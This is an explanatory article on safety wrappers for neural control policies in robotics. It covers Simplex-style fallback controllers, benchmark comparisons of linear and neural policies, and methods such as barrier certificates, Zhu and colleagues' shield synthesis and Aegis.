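# Can a simple controller keep a neural policy safe without matching its performance?

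## What is a safety wrapper, and why might a simple one be enough?

A safety wrapper is software that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It checks each action the controller proposes, passes on the safe ones, and replaces or corrects the rest. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1990s so that factories could try new control software on running equipment, and it is now also used with neural networks. A trained network often controls a robot or vehicle well, but it is hard to prove that it will never cause a crash, because its thousands of learned numbers have no visible relation to the requirement an engineer wants to check. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best network verifiers of the time were ineffective for neural controllers that must stay safe indefinitely in a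 system with complicated dynamics. With a wrapper, the safety proof covers the wrapper rather than the network, and it holds whatever the network does.

To replace a bad action, the wrapper needs its own controller, called the fallback controller, which must be simple enough to prove safe. Simple controllers tend to be worse at the task. Whether a worse controller can still keep a better one safe depends on how hard it is to stay safe compared with performing the task well.

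### States, actions and failure

For example, a motor can keep a pendulum upright on its pivot by pushing it one way or the other. The *state* of the system is the information needed to predict its next move, which here is the pendulum's angle η from the vertical and its angular velocity ω. The *action* is a single number that gives the strength and direction of the push. The push stays constant within each short time step, which lasts a hundredth of a second in the simulations of Zhu and colleagues.

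A *policy* is a rule that maps the current state to an action. It can be a neural network or a *linear controller*, whose action is a weighted sum of the state variables. One linear controller that Zhu and colleagues found for the pendulum is −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes hard to the left if the pendulum leans right and is still moving right. This controller has two coefficients, while a network of the size they used in most of their tests, with hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons, would have nearly 49,000 weights for the same job. The *controller class* is the set of controllers a designer is willing to consider, such as all linear formulas.

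The states that count as failure form the *unsafe set*, which a safe controller never lets the system enter. In the first version of the example, the pendulum starts within 20° of upright, and the unsafe set contains every state in which its angle reaches 90° or its angular velocity reaches 90° per second, in either direction.

### Safe now, doomed later

A system can be outside the unsafe set now and still be unable to avoid entering it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on wrappers, gives the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no brake can stop it in time.

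They also work out when a car can still avoid the wall. Let *d* be the distance to the wall and *v* the speed towards it, in units where the maximum acceleration in either direction is 1. Stopping from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/2, so a car heading for the wall can avoid it exactly when *v*² ≤ 2*d*. If *v*² is greater than 2*d*, the collision is already unavoidable.

A *controlled invariant set* is a set of states that some controller can keep the system inside forever. Merging two such sets gives another one, so there is a largest controlled invariant set that contains no unsafe state. Control theorists call this the *maximal safe set* or the viability kernel. The system can avoid failure forever if it starts inside this set, but not if it starts outside. The set's size depends on the machine as well as on which states are unsafe. For example, a car with better brakes has a larger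 maximal safe set.

In the example of the car and the wall, a very simple controller can keep the car safe from every state in the maximal safe set, meaning every state from which some controller could avoid a crash. It ignores the state and always applies full acceleration away from the wall. It is useless for driving, because it stops the car and then reverses forever.

Hobbs and colleagues also treat the same vehicle with its position *x* and speed *v* both confined between −1 and 1. Constant reversing now takes it out at the far side, so the controller has to depend on the state. A linear controller, −*x* − *v*, cut off at the motor's limits, is enough. The proof uses an ellipse, 1.2*x*² + 0.2*xv* + 1.1*v*² ≤ 1, which the vehicle never leaves once it is inside. The ellipse has an area of about 2.74, while the stopping-distance rule gives the maximal safe set an area of about 3.67, so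 the proof covers roughly three quarters of the states that some controller could keep safe. Part of the shortfall comes from the proof rather than the linear controller, because a slightly larger ellipse of the same shape would also have worked.

An ellipse used in this way is a simple case of a *barrier certificate*, a function of the state that is positive at every unsafe state, is zero or negative at every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next under a given controller. The function therefore stays at or below zero throughout every run, so no run reaches an unsafe state.

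### What the wrapper does at each step

The basic wrapper consists of a model of the machine, a fallback controller, and a set *S* of states that the fallback controller provably never leaves. At each time step, the policy reads the state and proposes an action, and a monitor uses the model to predict the resulting state. If the predicted state is in *S*, the wrapper lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the fallback controller's action for the current state instead, and the step is called an *intervention*.

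A system that starts in *S* stays in *S*, which contains no unsafe state. At each step, either the monitor accepts the policy's action after checking that the next state is in *S*, or the fallback controller acts and keeps the system in *S*. This argument depends on an accurate model and a sound proof for the fallback controller. It holds whether the policy is a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the proof.

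However, the monitor blocks every action that leads out of *S*, even if a more capable controller might be able to recover from the resulting state. A wrapper's *permissiveness* is how much freedom it leaves the policy. A perfectly permissive wrapper would block only actions that leave the maximal safe set.

This basic design has variants. Some wrappers simulate the fallback controller from the predicted state to check whether it still reaches a state known to be safe, instead of computing a safe set in advance. Others look for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, without switching controllers. Still others keep using the fallback controller after an intervention until the system meets some release condition.

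### Simplex and its many names

The scheme goes back to the Simplex architecture, described in an early account by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Simplex addressed a problem unrelated to neural networks. Factories and defence systems were running outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt a plant or worse. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. This made an upgrade pointless if only a minority of the computers ran it, because they would be outvoted, and dangerous if a majority did, because a bug would bring the system down.

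Sha and colleagues proposed that the redundant controllers could do different things. They separated safety specifications, which exclude states involving damage or injury, from performance specifications such as response time and tracking error. Two controllers could then substitute for each other as long as both met the stated requirements, much as infant formula can replace breast milk for basic nutrition without being its equal. They demonstrated the idea with a personal computer that balanced a pendulum, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran. People could introduce any bug at the application level, and their changes could improve the control but not make it worse. A few years later, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the architecture to a deposition process used in semiconductor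 manufacturing.

Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity", a phrase from the title of a 2001 article. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting routine but cannot verify a fast one. They can run the fast one under a time limit, check that its output is in order, and fall back on the slow one if the check fails or time runs out. The result is always correct and usually fast. Control is harder than sorting in one respect, since there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. The monitor instead checks whether the command leads to a state from which the simple controller can recover.

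Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. The 747 laws are not mathematically simple, but Sha counts them as simple because 25 years of use had made them well understood. In the Simplex tradition, "simple" mostly means that somebody can vouch for the controller. Restricting the fallback controller to a particular mathematical form, such as a linear formula, is a stricter requirement.

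*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) uses "Simplex" in its current sense, for an architecture with an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a switching logic, which other papers call the decision module. The switching logic keeps the system within the "recoverable region", the states from which the baseline controller can guarantee safety. The paper criticizes many Simplex papers for assuming a verified baseline controller and a correct switching rule, which leaves out the hard part. Other fields reinvented the arrangement under other names, and the terminology is confusing.

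| Term used here | Simplex | Runtime assurance | Shielding of neural policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety wrapper | Simplex architecture | Runtime assurance mechanism, safety filter | Shield |
| Policy | Advanced controller | Primary controller | Neural policy |
| Monitor | Decision module, switching logic | Boundary monitor and decision logic | Check against an invariant |
| Fallback controller | Baseline controller, safe controller | Backup or recovery controller | Verified program |
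| States the wrapper allows | Recoverable region | Safe operational region | Inductive invariant |

This table won't prevent all confusion. Hobbs and colleagues list "baseline controller" as a name that some authors give to the *primary* controller, which is the opposite of its meaning in Simplex.

A neural network can serve as the advanced controller without any change to the scheme. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used one this way on a physical pendulum and a small rover. They write that the fallback controller typically just halts the machine or applies classical control.

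### The hypothesis

Sha's principle leaves open how simple the fallback controller can be. Zhu and colleagues use a "linear reduction", a linear controller fitted to imitate the neural policy while staying safe. They note that a robot under a linear policy can learn to stand up but not to walk efficiently. If safety is the only concern, though, they posit that "a linear reduction can be sufficiently expressive to describe necessary safety constraints". The linear controller does not have to match the neural policy's performance, because the neural policy remains in control almost all the time.

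The car example shows why this is plausible. When the car is far from the wall and moving slowly, it can accelerate, brake or coast for the next step and remain in the maximal safe set. Safety restricts the choice of action only near the boundary of the set, and even there the action often only has to lie in some range. To perform well, however, a policy has to choose something close to the best acceleration in every state, such as the one that gets the car to its destination soonest or with the least fuel. A fallback controller that takes over for single steps only needs to choose an action in the safe range near the boundary, and can perform arbitrarily badly elsewhere.

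It also has no mission to complete. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which get the system out of danger and hand it back, from reversionary controllers, which take over the remaining task. The bet on linear controllers is much safer for recovery than for reversion. (If a simple controller could do the whole job acceptably, they advise against using a wrapper at all.)

A simple controller may not be enough at the boundary of the safe set. On the edge of the car's maximal safe set, where *v*² = 2*d*, full braking is the only action that works, and it is the same action all along the edge. In another system, the right action may vary along the edge in a way that no single weighted sum can follow. The pendulum suggests how this can happen. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the limit on its angle from 90° to 23°, their method produced three linear formulas instead of one,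 with a rule for choosing among them according to the state. That program is still very small compared with the network, but it is no longer a linear controller.

So the hypothesis can fail in more than one way, and it helps to ask three separate questions. Can any controller in the simple class keep the system in a safe set that includes its starting states? How large is that set compared with the maximal safe set? How much performance does the policy lose by staying inside it? The policy may lose little even if the set is small. With the 90° limit, the set that Zhu and colleagues could prove safe for their linear controller was much smaller than the range the limit allowed, yet the wrapper never had to intervene in their simulations.

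## Do simple controllers perform worse at the task itself?

Zhu and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment for their remark that a robot under a linear policy can learn to stand up but not to walk efficiently. The paper reporting that experiment mainly argues that linear policies perform about as well as networks, and it tests no safety constraint.

### Six simulated robots in 2017

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. By 2017 this method had taught simulated robots to run, and many researchers credited the multi-layer networks used as policies. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) tested whether these networks were necessary. They used six standard tasks from the public benchmark set OpenAI Gym, in which a simulated body earns reward for moving forward.

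Their linear policy sets each motor's torque to a weighted sum of the joint positions and velocities, plus a constant. They also tried a slightly richer policy, which applies sine functions to random mixtures of the same readings and takes a weighted sum of the results. Training changes only the weights in that last sum, so this random-feature policy is a two-layer network with a frozen first layer. They trained both policies with a natural policy gradient, a method that shifts the weights towards actions that brought more reward than expected. For comparison, they used scores published on the Gym website for neural networks trained with a closely related method.

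| Robot | Linear | Random features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3651 | 3810 | 3668 |
| Cheetah | 4149 | 6620 | 4800 |
| Walker | 5234 | 5867 | 5594 |
| Ant | 4607 | 4816 | 5007 |
| Humanoid | 6440 | 6849 | 6482 |

The linear policy scored within 1% of the network on the hopper and the humanoid, and 6% to 14% below it on the walker, the ant and the cheetah. On the swimmer, it scored almost three times as high as the network. The random-feature policy beat the network on every robot except the ant. These figures may slightly overstate how well the simple policies perform, because they leave out the random noise that training adds to each action. With the noise included, the linear policy scored 4881 on the walker and 3980 on the ant.

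Rajeswaran and colleagues had more doubts about the benchmarks than about the scores. Every run starts in nearly the same posture, and a walker run ends as soon as the robot falls. The policies therefore learned little beyond one repeating gait, and a small push was enough to make the walker fall and not get up. So the researchers designed harder versions of four of the tasks. In the new walker task, some runs start with the robot lying on the ground, no run ends early, and the policy is rewarded for both speed and keeping the torso near a set height.

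In the experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, a policy with 500 random features did best, followed by the neural network and then the linear policy. The linear policy could get off the ground and move forward, but it was "unable to learn as efficient a walking gait". Rajeswaran and colleagues said the linear policies in the harder tasks were not exemplary but "not terrible either". They concluded that researchers should stop using complex networks by default unless a side-by-side comparison favours them.

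### From getting up to staying safe

Zhu and colleagues reported the walker result accurately but left out that a random-feature policy had beaten the network on the same task. They also made clear that they only "posit" the next step, from standing up to safety. Shi, He and colleagues (2024) dropped that hedge when they justified their own linear wrapper in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*. They list the 2017 paper among studies that have demonstrated that linear policies capture the core functions of more complex controllers. In their retelling, robots with linear policies may not walk like those with neural policies but can still stand, "achieving critical safety-relevant behaviors".

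The original experiment doesn't show that a linear policy can serve as a safety fallback. In the modified walker task, a fall reduces the reward but doesn't end the run, and some runs begin with the robot already down. For a wrapper meant to prevent falls, those runs would start inside the unsafe set. A fallback controller has to keep the robot from ever reaching the ground, while the linear walker learned to get up after falling. That skill is useful, but Rajeswaran and colleagues scored it through reward and proved nothing about which states the robot would avoid. It is also a single result on one robot.

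Better evidence for the hypothesis turned up a year later, as a nuisance in someone else's training runs.

### The same linear formula, trained differently

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) kept the linear policy and changed how it learns. The method picks a small random change to all the weights, then runs the robot once with the change added and once with it subtracted. It moves the weights towards the better of the two, in proportion to the difference in reward, and averages each update over many random changes. To work on hard tasks, it also divides each update by the spread of the rewards, puts all the sensor readings on a common scale, and discards the random changes that earned the least reward.

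Mania and colleagues' best linear policies scored 11,389 on the walker and 11,600 on the humanoid, about twice what Rajeswaran and colleagues achieved with linear policies on the same robots. Both groups searched the same class of controllers, so the improvement must come from the search, including how long it ran and how many settings the researchers tried. Mania and colleagues took their best scores across all settings and three random starting points. When they fixed the settings and trained from 100 random starting points, they succeeded about 70% of the time on most robots but only 20% on the walker.

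Networks still had a clear lead on one robot, the cheetah. After ten million simulation steps, the linear policy averaged 5024, while a network trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), then a new reinforcement learning method, averaged roughly 11,500. The linear policies did slightly better than SAC on the hopper and the walker.

Mania and colleagues also found a flaw in the humanoid benchmark. It awards 5 points for every step on which the robot has not fallen, so a humanoid that stands still for a full run of 1000 steps scores nearly 5000. Most of the 6440 and 6482 points in the table above could therefore come from staying upright. When the researchers trained with this bonus, random search kept finding linear policies that made the robots stand still for the whole run, so they had to remove the bonus during training to get the robots to walk at all.

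Those motionless robots are more relevant to a wrapper than the walker that got up. A fall ended the run and cut off the bonus, so linear policies learned to avoid falling for a thousand steps, though they achieved nothing else. A fallback controller has to do something close to this. The evidence is limited because the robots started upright, nobody pushed them, and nobody proved that they would stay up.

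Zhu and colleagues later ran into the limits of random search themselves. They wanted a linear controller that would keep a pendulum from falling using only weak pushes, between −1 and 1. Neither policy gradients nor random search found one, despite many attempts at tuning. When they trained a neural network first and fitted a linear formula to imitate it, they quickly got one that met the limit, so direct training had failed even though a suitable linear controller existed.

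### Legged robots with very few parameters

Researchers who applied linear policies to four-legged robots often gave them an easier job than setting torques. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains* (Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes such a policy for the robot Stoch 2. The policy, a single table of 220 numbers, takes the body's last three orientations and the slope of the ground as input, and sets the position, direction and length of the half-ellipse that each foot traces. Conventional software then works out the joint angles and drives the motors. The researchers trained the policy in simulation on slopes of up to 11° and with sideways shoves of 60 to 120 newtons, and the simulated robot handled both.

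Only part of the controller in this design is linear. The half-ellipse already has the shape of a step, and an engineer supplied the nonlinear calculation that converts foot position to joint angles. The linear part only adjusts a gait that mostly works already. The choice of inputs can help in a similar way. Mhaske and Mandhare (2025), in *Ground contact and reaction force sensing for linear policy control*, added readings of ground contact and reaction forces to a linear policy for a four-legged robot. The robot then survived better, stayed steadier under disturbances and adapted better to conditions outside its training.

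Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) removed the controller's inputs altogether in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*. Each joint follows a sine wave whatever the robot is doing, and a standard motor controller keeps the joint on its wave. Training sets the size, offset and timing of each wave, plus two speeds that all the joints share, one for each half of the cycle.

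In simulation, the oscillators matched or beat linear policies from random search on four of five robots after a million steps. SAC networks scored far higher than the oscillators on most of the robots, with 4514 against 1235 on the ant and 10,538 against 2400 on the cheetah. The oscillators beat SAC only on the swimmer.

Raffin and colleagues trained both kinds of controller in simulation for a cat-sized robot with springs in its legs. When they ran the controllers on the real robot, the performance ranking reversed.

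| Controller | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC network | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Oscillators | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The oscillators, with fewer than 25 adjustable parameters, produced the fastest walk yet recorded for this robot. The network had learned to send rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator but barely moved the real robot's legs. The comparison puts the network at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulated physics during training or adjusting the reward. Still, it shows that controllers may rank differently in simulation and on a real robot.

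The oscillators would nevertheless make a bad fallback controller because, as Raffin and colleagues acknowledge, a controller that never reads the state is vulnerable to disturbances and cannot recover from a fall. By contrast, the car controller that always accelerates away from the wall is safe but useless for driving. A controller's score at the task is therefore a poor guide to its value in a wrapper.

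### Very small networks in 2026

A designer who finds linear formulas too restrictive can use a smaller network instead. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. The two tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a quadrotor to a target by directly setting the thrust of its four rotors. The quadrotor networks have between 44 and 1604 parameters, while conventional policies can have hundreds of thousands.

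Their training method, an evolution strategy, is closely related to random search over the weights. After training, they test the policy in many randomly drawn simulations. If any run breaks a safety limit or has a reward below a stated minimum, they add it to the training set and start again. If a policy passes, they can say with 99% confidence that at most 1% of situations drawn from the same distribution lead to a violation or to a reward below the minimum. This statistical guarantee is weaker than a barrier certificate, which rules out all violations in the model for any length of time.

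On the cart and pole, networks of all five sizes passed, even the one with two neurons per layer. On the quadrotor, the 2-neuron and 4-neuron networks failed when the controller acted 50 times a second, and the 2-neuron network also failed at 100 times a second. One likely reason for the smallest network's failure is that all its information passes through two neurons, so its four rotor commands can vary in only two independent ways, while a quadrotor has to control its lift and its rotation about three axes. A linear controller for the quadrotor would have 48 weights, slightly more than this network's 44 parameters, and no such bottleneck. When Cao and colleagues added each network's output to that of a fixed linear controller, all five sizes passed.

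Among the networks that passed, the larger ones tended to have smaller verified regions, because the evolution strategy searches less accurately when there are more weights to adjust. Networks of the same sizes trained with a safety-constrained version of SAC never passed on the quadrotor. This suggests that the training method matters more than size, but the very different computing budgets weaken the evidence. The SAC runs took about three hours on one processor core, while the evolution strategy could take more than ten hours on the quadrotor and used up to 1000 cores at once.

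The best networks also worked on real machines without further training. One steadied the cart and pole from the farthest starting position the track allowed, and another flew a quadrotor through waypoints in an indoor cage. The combination of network and linear controller, which had the best record in simulation, crashed the real quadrotor at both control rates. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which they had designed from an approximate model of the quadrotor.

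On a small microcontroller, the policies needed 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory and 0.25 to 3.67 microjoules per decision, and used less than 2.6% of the available time. A linear fallback controller would therefore save little computation over a small network, and the better reason to prefer one is that it is easier to prove safe.

### What produces the gap

Some of the apparent weakness of linear policies comes from how people trained them. On the cheetah, Rajeswaran and colleagues' linear policy scored 4149, and adding random features raised the score to 6620 with the same training method. But the best linear policy that Mania and colleagues found scored 6722 on the same robot, so a linear policy can reach that score without the extra features. SAC networks still lead, at around 11,500. The obvious explanation for their lead is capacity, the range of behaviours a controller class can express,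 although no one has ruled out a better linear policy.

The range of states the robot encounters also matters, and probably explains the modified walker's results. A linear policy computes each torque as a weighted sum of the readings, so ten more degrees of knee bend change the torque by the same amount whether the robot is striding or lying down. Walking repeats one short cycle, so one set of weights can be enough. A robot that also has to get up needs different responses on the ground, so a linear policy's weights have to be a compromise between the two tasks.

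In all these tasks, the policy receives a short list of physical measurements of the robot's situation. A policy that handles objects using camera images would first have to find the objects in them, and a weighted sum of pixels is unlikely to do that well. The success of linear policies at walking is therefore no evidence that they could handle objects using a camera.

A larger network isn't always the remedy either. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied policies that learn only from recordings of an expert, without knowing how the system responds to actions. They proved that in some stable systems, any smooth policy that always gives the same action in the same state makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is just as smooth and predictable. The result applies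 to a linear formula and to a smooth network of any size. In their simulations, a policy that generates actions from random noise did better than a standard network, and committing to several actions at a time helped further. Varied demonstrations can also solve the problem. The theorem doesn't apply to Zhu and colleagues' method, because they run each candidate controller in a model of the system and query the network for its action in the states that come up.

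Simple controllers therefore perform worse on some tasks but not on others. When Zhu and colleagues ran their fallback controllers without the network, the controllers took longer to settle the system in all fifteen tests, but the researchers had fitted them for imitation and safety rather than speed. Linear policies did best when the robot stayed close to one familiar motion. A fallback controller takes over near the edge of its safe set, which may be far from any such motion, so high benchmark scores are weak evidence that a linear controller would work as a fallback.

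## How is a linear shield built and proved safe?

A linear shield is a safety wrapper whose fallback controller is linear. A designer has to search for the controller's weights with safety in mind and then prove that the controller is safe, because good task scores don't show that it can serve as a fallback. Zhu and colleagues developed a complete procedure for this in 2019. Shi and colleagues later introduced Aegis, which replaces most of the steps with less computationally demanding ones. Both methods produce a linear controller and a proof that it is safe. But they use different rules for deciding when the network may act, and under the Aegis rule the proof does not extend to the network and wrapper together.

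### Imitating the network

Zhu and colleagues start with a trained network and a template for the fallback controller, a linear formula whose weights are not yet set. They let a candidate controller drive the simulated system and score it at every state it reaches. In a safe state, the score is minus the squared difference between the candidate's action and the action the network would have taken there. In an unsafe state, it is a large negative constant. The best weights are those with the highest expected total score over a run.

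The candidate controls the system because a formula fitted to recordings of the network would be accurate in the states the network visits, but its small errors would soon take the system to other states. The method only needs the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size or structure.

To find the weights, Zhu and colleagues use a random search like the one Mania and colleagues applied to walking robots, with this score in place of the reward. The weights θ start at zero. If δ is the random direction, ν is a small number, and the weights θ + νδ and θ − νδ earn total scores of *d*₊ and *d*₋, the update is:

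θ ← θ + α × (*d*₊ − *d*₋)/ν × δ

The number α sets the size of the update. Suppose the pendulum controller's current weights are (−10, −5), the random direction is (1, −0.5) and ν is 0.1. The algorithm simulates the pendulum with weights (−9.9, −5.05) and then (−10.1, −4.95). If these score −40 and −44, the difference is 4, and dividing it by ν gives 40. With α = 0.001, the weights move by 0.04 times the random direction, to (−9.96, −5.02).

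The penalty steers the search away from weights that fail in simulation. It does not prove the shield safe, because the search samples only a limited number of runs, each with a fixed number of steps.

### Searching for a certificate

The proof is a barrier certificate, a function *E* such that *E*(*s*) > 0 for every unsafe state *s*, *E*(*s*) ≤ 0 for every starting state *s*, and *E*(*s*′) ≤ *E*(*s*) whenever the linear controller takes the system from *s* to *s*′ in one step. The states where *E*(*s*) ≤ 0 form the wrapper's safe set.

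Zhu and colleagues look for *E* among the polynomials up to a chosen degree, usually four. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients for the pendulum, which has two state variables, and 4845 for their model of a line of eight cars, which has 16.

Each condition covers infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check them one at a time. A solver instead tries to rewrite the conditions as sums of squares. For example, 2*x*² − 2*xy* + *y*² equals *x*² + (*x* − *y*)², so it cannot be negative. Extra terms can restrict a condition to the region where it must hold, such as the unsafe set. Once the linear controller is fixed, the unknown coefficients enter all three conditions linearly, so the average of two valid certificates is also valid. This makes the search a convex optimization problem, which standard solvers handle well.

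When the search fails, the controller may be unsafe, or it may be safe but need a certificate more complicated than a degree-four polynomial. The solver doesn't produce an example of an unsafe run, so the designer has no concrete mistake to correct.

### Joining several linear controllers

When a proof fails, the algorithm tries to prove less. It looks for a controller that is safe from only some of the starting states, and repeats this until the verified pieces cover them all:

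1. Pick a starting state that no certificate covers yet, and draw a box around it. The first box is large enough to hold every starting state.
2. Search for a linear controller that imitates the network from the starting states in the box, and then for a certificate.
3. If there is no certificate, halve the size of the box and go back to step 2.
4. If there is one, store the controller with its certificate. Stop if the stored certificates cover all the starting states, and otherwise go back to step 1.

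Zhu and colleagues call a starting state a "counterexample" if no proof covers it yet, although nobody has shown that the system fails from there. A separate program, which decides whether a set of inequalities has a solution, either finds such a state or confirms that none is left.

The stored pieces form a program with if-then branches. With two controllers, *P*₁ and *P*₂, and their certificates, *E*₁ and *E*₂, the program uses *P*₁ wherever *E*₁ ≤ 0, and *P*₂ in any other state where *E*₂ ≤ 0. Each controller keeps its own certificate at or below zero while it runs. This holds for *P*₂ even if the system crosses into the region where the program switches to *P*₁. Every step therefore ends in a state that at least one certificate covers.

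The loop may never finish, because the box can keep shrinking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when even a tiny box fails, the network may be unsafe from that state, or the template may be too limited. The loop did finish on all their test systems.

At run time, the linear shield is the basic wrapper with its one-step prediction. The safe set contains every state that at least one certificate covers. When the shield intervenes, it uses the linear controller that the program assigns to the current state.

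### Two controllers for one oscillator

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the method with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its state is a position *x* and a velocity *y*. With an action *a*, the velocity changes at the rate −0.6*y* − *x* − *x*³ + *a*. The oscillator can start anywhere with *x* between −2.5 and 2.5 and *y* between −2 and 2, and *x* and *y* must both stay between −5 and 5.

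The algorithm first picked a starting state near the middle, at *x* = −0.46 and *y* = −0.36. No proof worked for the full range of starting states, so the algorithm shrank the range until it could verify *P*₁ = 0.39*x* − 1.41*y*. The certificate for *P*₁ does not cover the starting state (2.249, 2), so the algorithm then searched around that state and found *P*₂ = 0.88*x* − 2.34*y*. The table gives the values of the two published certificates at (2.249, 2) and at the four corners of the full starting range. A negative value means the certificate covers the state.

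| Starting state (*x*, *y*) | *E*₁, for 0.39*x* − 1.41*y* | *E*₂, for 0.88*x* − 2.34*y* |
|---|---|---|
| (2.249, 2) | 1129 | −164 |
| (2.5, 2) | 1678 | −7 |
| (2.5, −2) | 561 | −105 |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | 105 |
| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | 213 |

*E*₁ covers the left-hand corners but not the right-hand ones, and *E*₂ does the opposite. Together they cover the whole starting range, though the margin is small at two of the corners.

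*P*₁ alone keeps the oscillator safe from all the starting states, although Zhu and colleagues write that neither controller does so by itself. Their statement is true only of the proofs, neither of which covers all the starting states. Under *P*₁, the velocity changes at the rate −2.01*y* − 0.61*x* − *x*³, as it would for a spring with friction. The friction removes energy, so the swings get smaller. Even from the worst corners of the starting region, the speed peaks at about 3.4 and the position at about 2.6, far below the limit of 5. The oscillator would stay within its limits even with no control, although its speed would then reach about 4.6.

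A controller can be safe even when a particular proof of its safety fails. Under *P*₁, the oscillator's energy is *y*²/2 + 0.305*x*² + *x*⁴/4, a polynomial of degree four that never increases. This energy would certify safety if every unsafe state had more of it than every starting state. However, the starting states at the corners have an energy of about 13.7, while the unsafe state with *x* = 0 and *y* = 5 has only 12.5. A proof based on energy levels alone therefore cannot rule out a run from a corner to that state. Such a run is impossible because friction removes too much energy on the way, but the proof does not account for how much is lost.

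Zhu and colleagues' loop adds a branch whenever it fails to prove a candidate controller safe, whether the cause is the candidate, the search for its weights or the polynomial. The number of branches is therefore an unreliable measure of how hard it is to keep the system safe. They take the three-branch program for the pendulum with a 23° limit as a sign that a single safe linear controller is "difficult (if not impossible)" to derive, but the extra branches could also be due to the search or the polynomial.

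### Aegis: a fitted model and a standard controller

Shi and colleagues criticized this kind of wrapper because it has to evaluate a model and a degree-four polynomial at every step, and because it blocks harmless actions when the certificate covers too little. The Aegis wrapper uses neither a model nor a certificate at run time. It computes the linear controller's action and compares it with the network's. If the two differ by more than a fixed threshold, it uses the linear controller's action. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

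The designer still needs a model to verify the linear controller. Aegis fits one by nudging each state variable and each command slightly up and down and measuring how much the system's rate of change responds. These slopes form two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*. In the model, the state *s* changes at the rate *As* + *Bc* under the command *c*. For a nonlinear system, this is an approximation that works best near an equilibrium, where the state does not change.

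The first candidate comes from a textbook method called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which finds the controller with the lowest total cost. Each step adds one penalty for distance from the target and another for the strength of the action. For example, suppose a system has one state variable, its next state is *s* + *c*, and each step costs *s*² + *c*². If the lowest total cost from state *s* onward is *ps*² for some number *p*, the best action minimizes *s*² + *c*² + *p*(*s* + *c*)², which gives *c* = −*ps*/(1 + *p*). Substituting this action into the cost and setting the result equal to *ps*² gives *p*² = *p* + 1, so *p* is about 1.618 and the best controller is −0.618*s*. Each step then shrinks the distance from the target to 38% of its previous value.

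The LQR cost function penalizes large deviations but doesn't depend on where the unsafe set begins. Zhu and colleagues found that LQR controllers regularly broke the safety limits in their experiments, so Aegis uses LQR only as a starting point.

### The starting states that stay safe forever

To check a candidate controller, Aegis computes its *maximal output admissible set*, which contains every starting state from which the controller keeps the system within its limits forever. For example, suppose a cart's position *x* increases by its velocity *v* at each step, and *v* increases by the action. Both *x* and *v* must stay between −1 and 1. The linear controller sets the action to −*x* − 2*v*.

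After one step, the position is *x* + *v* and the velocity is −(*x* + *v*). After two steps, both are zero. The cart therefore stays within its limits forever if it starts within them and *x* + *v* is between −1 and 1. This condition cuts two corners off the square of allowed states, leaving a hexagon with three quarters of its area. In the removed corners, the next position is out of bounds whatever the motor does. For this cart, the linear controller is therefore safe on the entire maximal safe set, provided the motor can deliver an action of up to 2 in either direction.

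Ossareh and Kolmanovsky (2023), in *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, describe the general procedure. A computer writes the limits that apply after one step, then after two, and so on, as inequalities on the starting state. At each stage, it solves linear programs to check whether the new inequalities exclude any state that the earlier ones allowed. Once they exclude none, no later inequalities will either, and the set of allowed starting states is complete. The procedure is guaranteed to finish if the system settles to its target under the controller, the full state can be determined from the constrained quantities over time, and the limits form a bounded region with flat sides around the target.

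Nobody knows in advance how many steps will be needed, and systems that settle slowly tend to need more. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky derive an upper bound on the number. Let *M* be the matrix that takes the state from one step to the next under the controller. Suppose the limits are symmetric around zero, and *M*ᵐ⁺¹ equals a weighted sum of lower powers of *M*, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Any constrained quantity at step *m* + 1 is then the same weighted sum of its earlier values, so if those were all within the limits, it is too. The same argument applies to every later step, so the inequalities after step *m* are redundant. For the cart, *M*² is zero, so the computer can stop after step 1.

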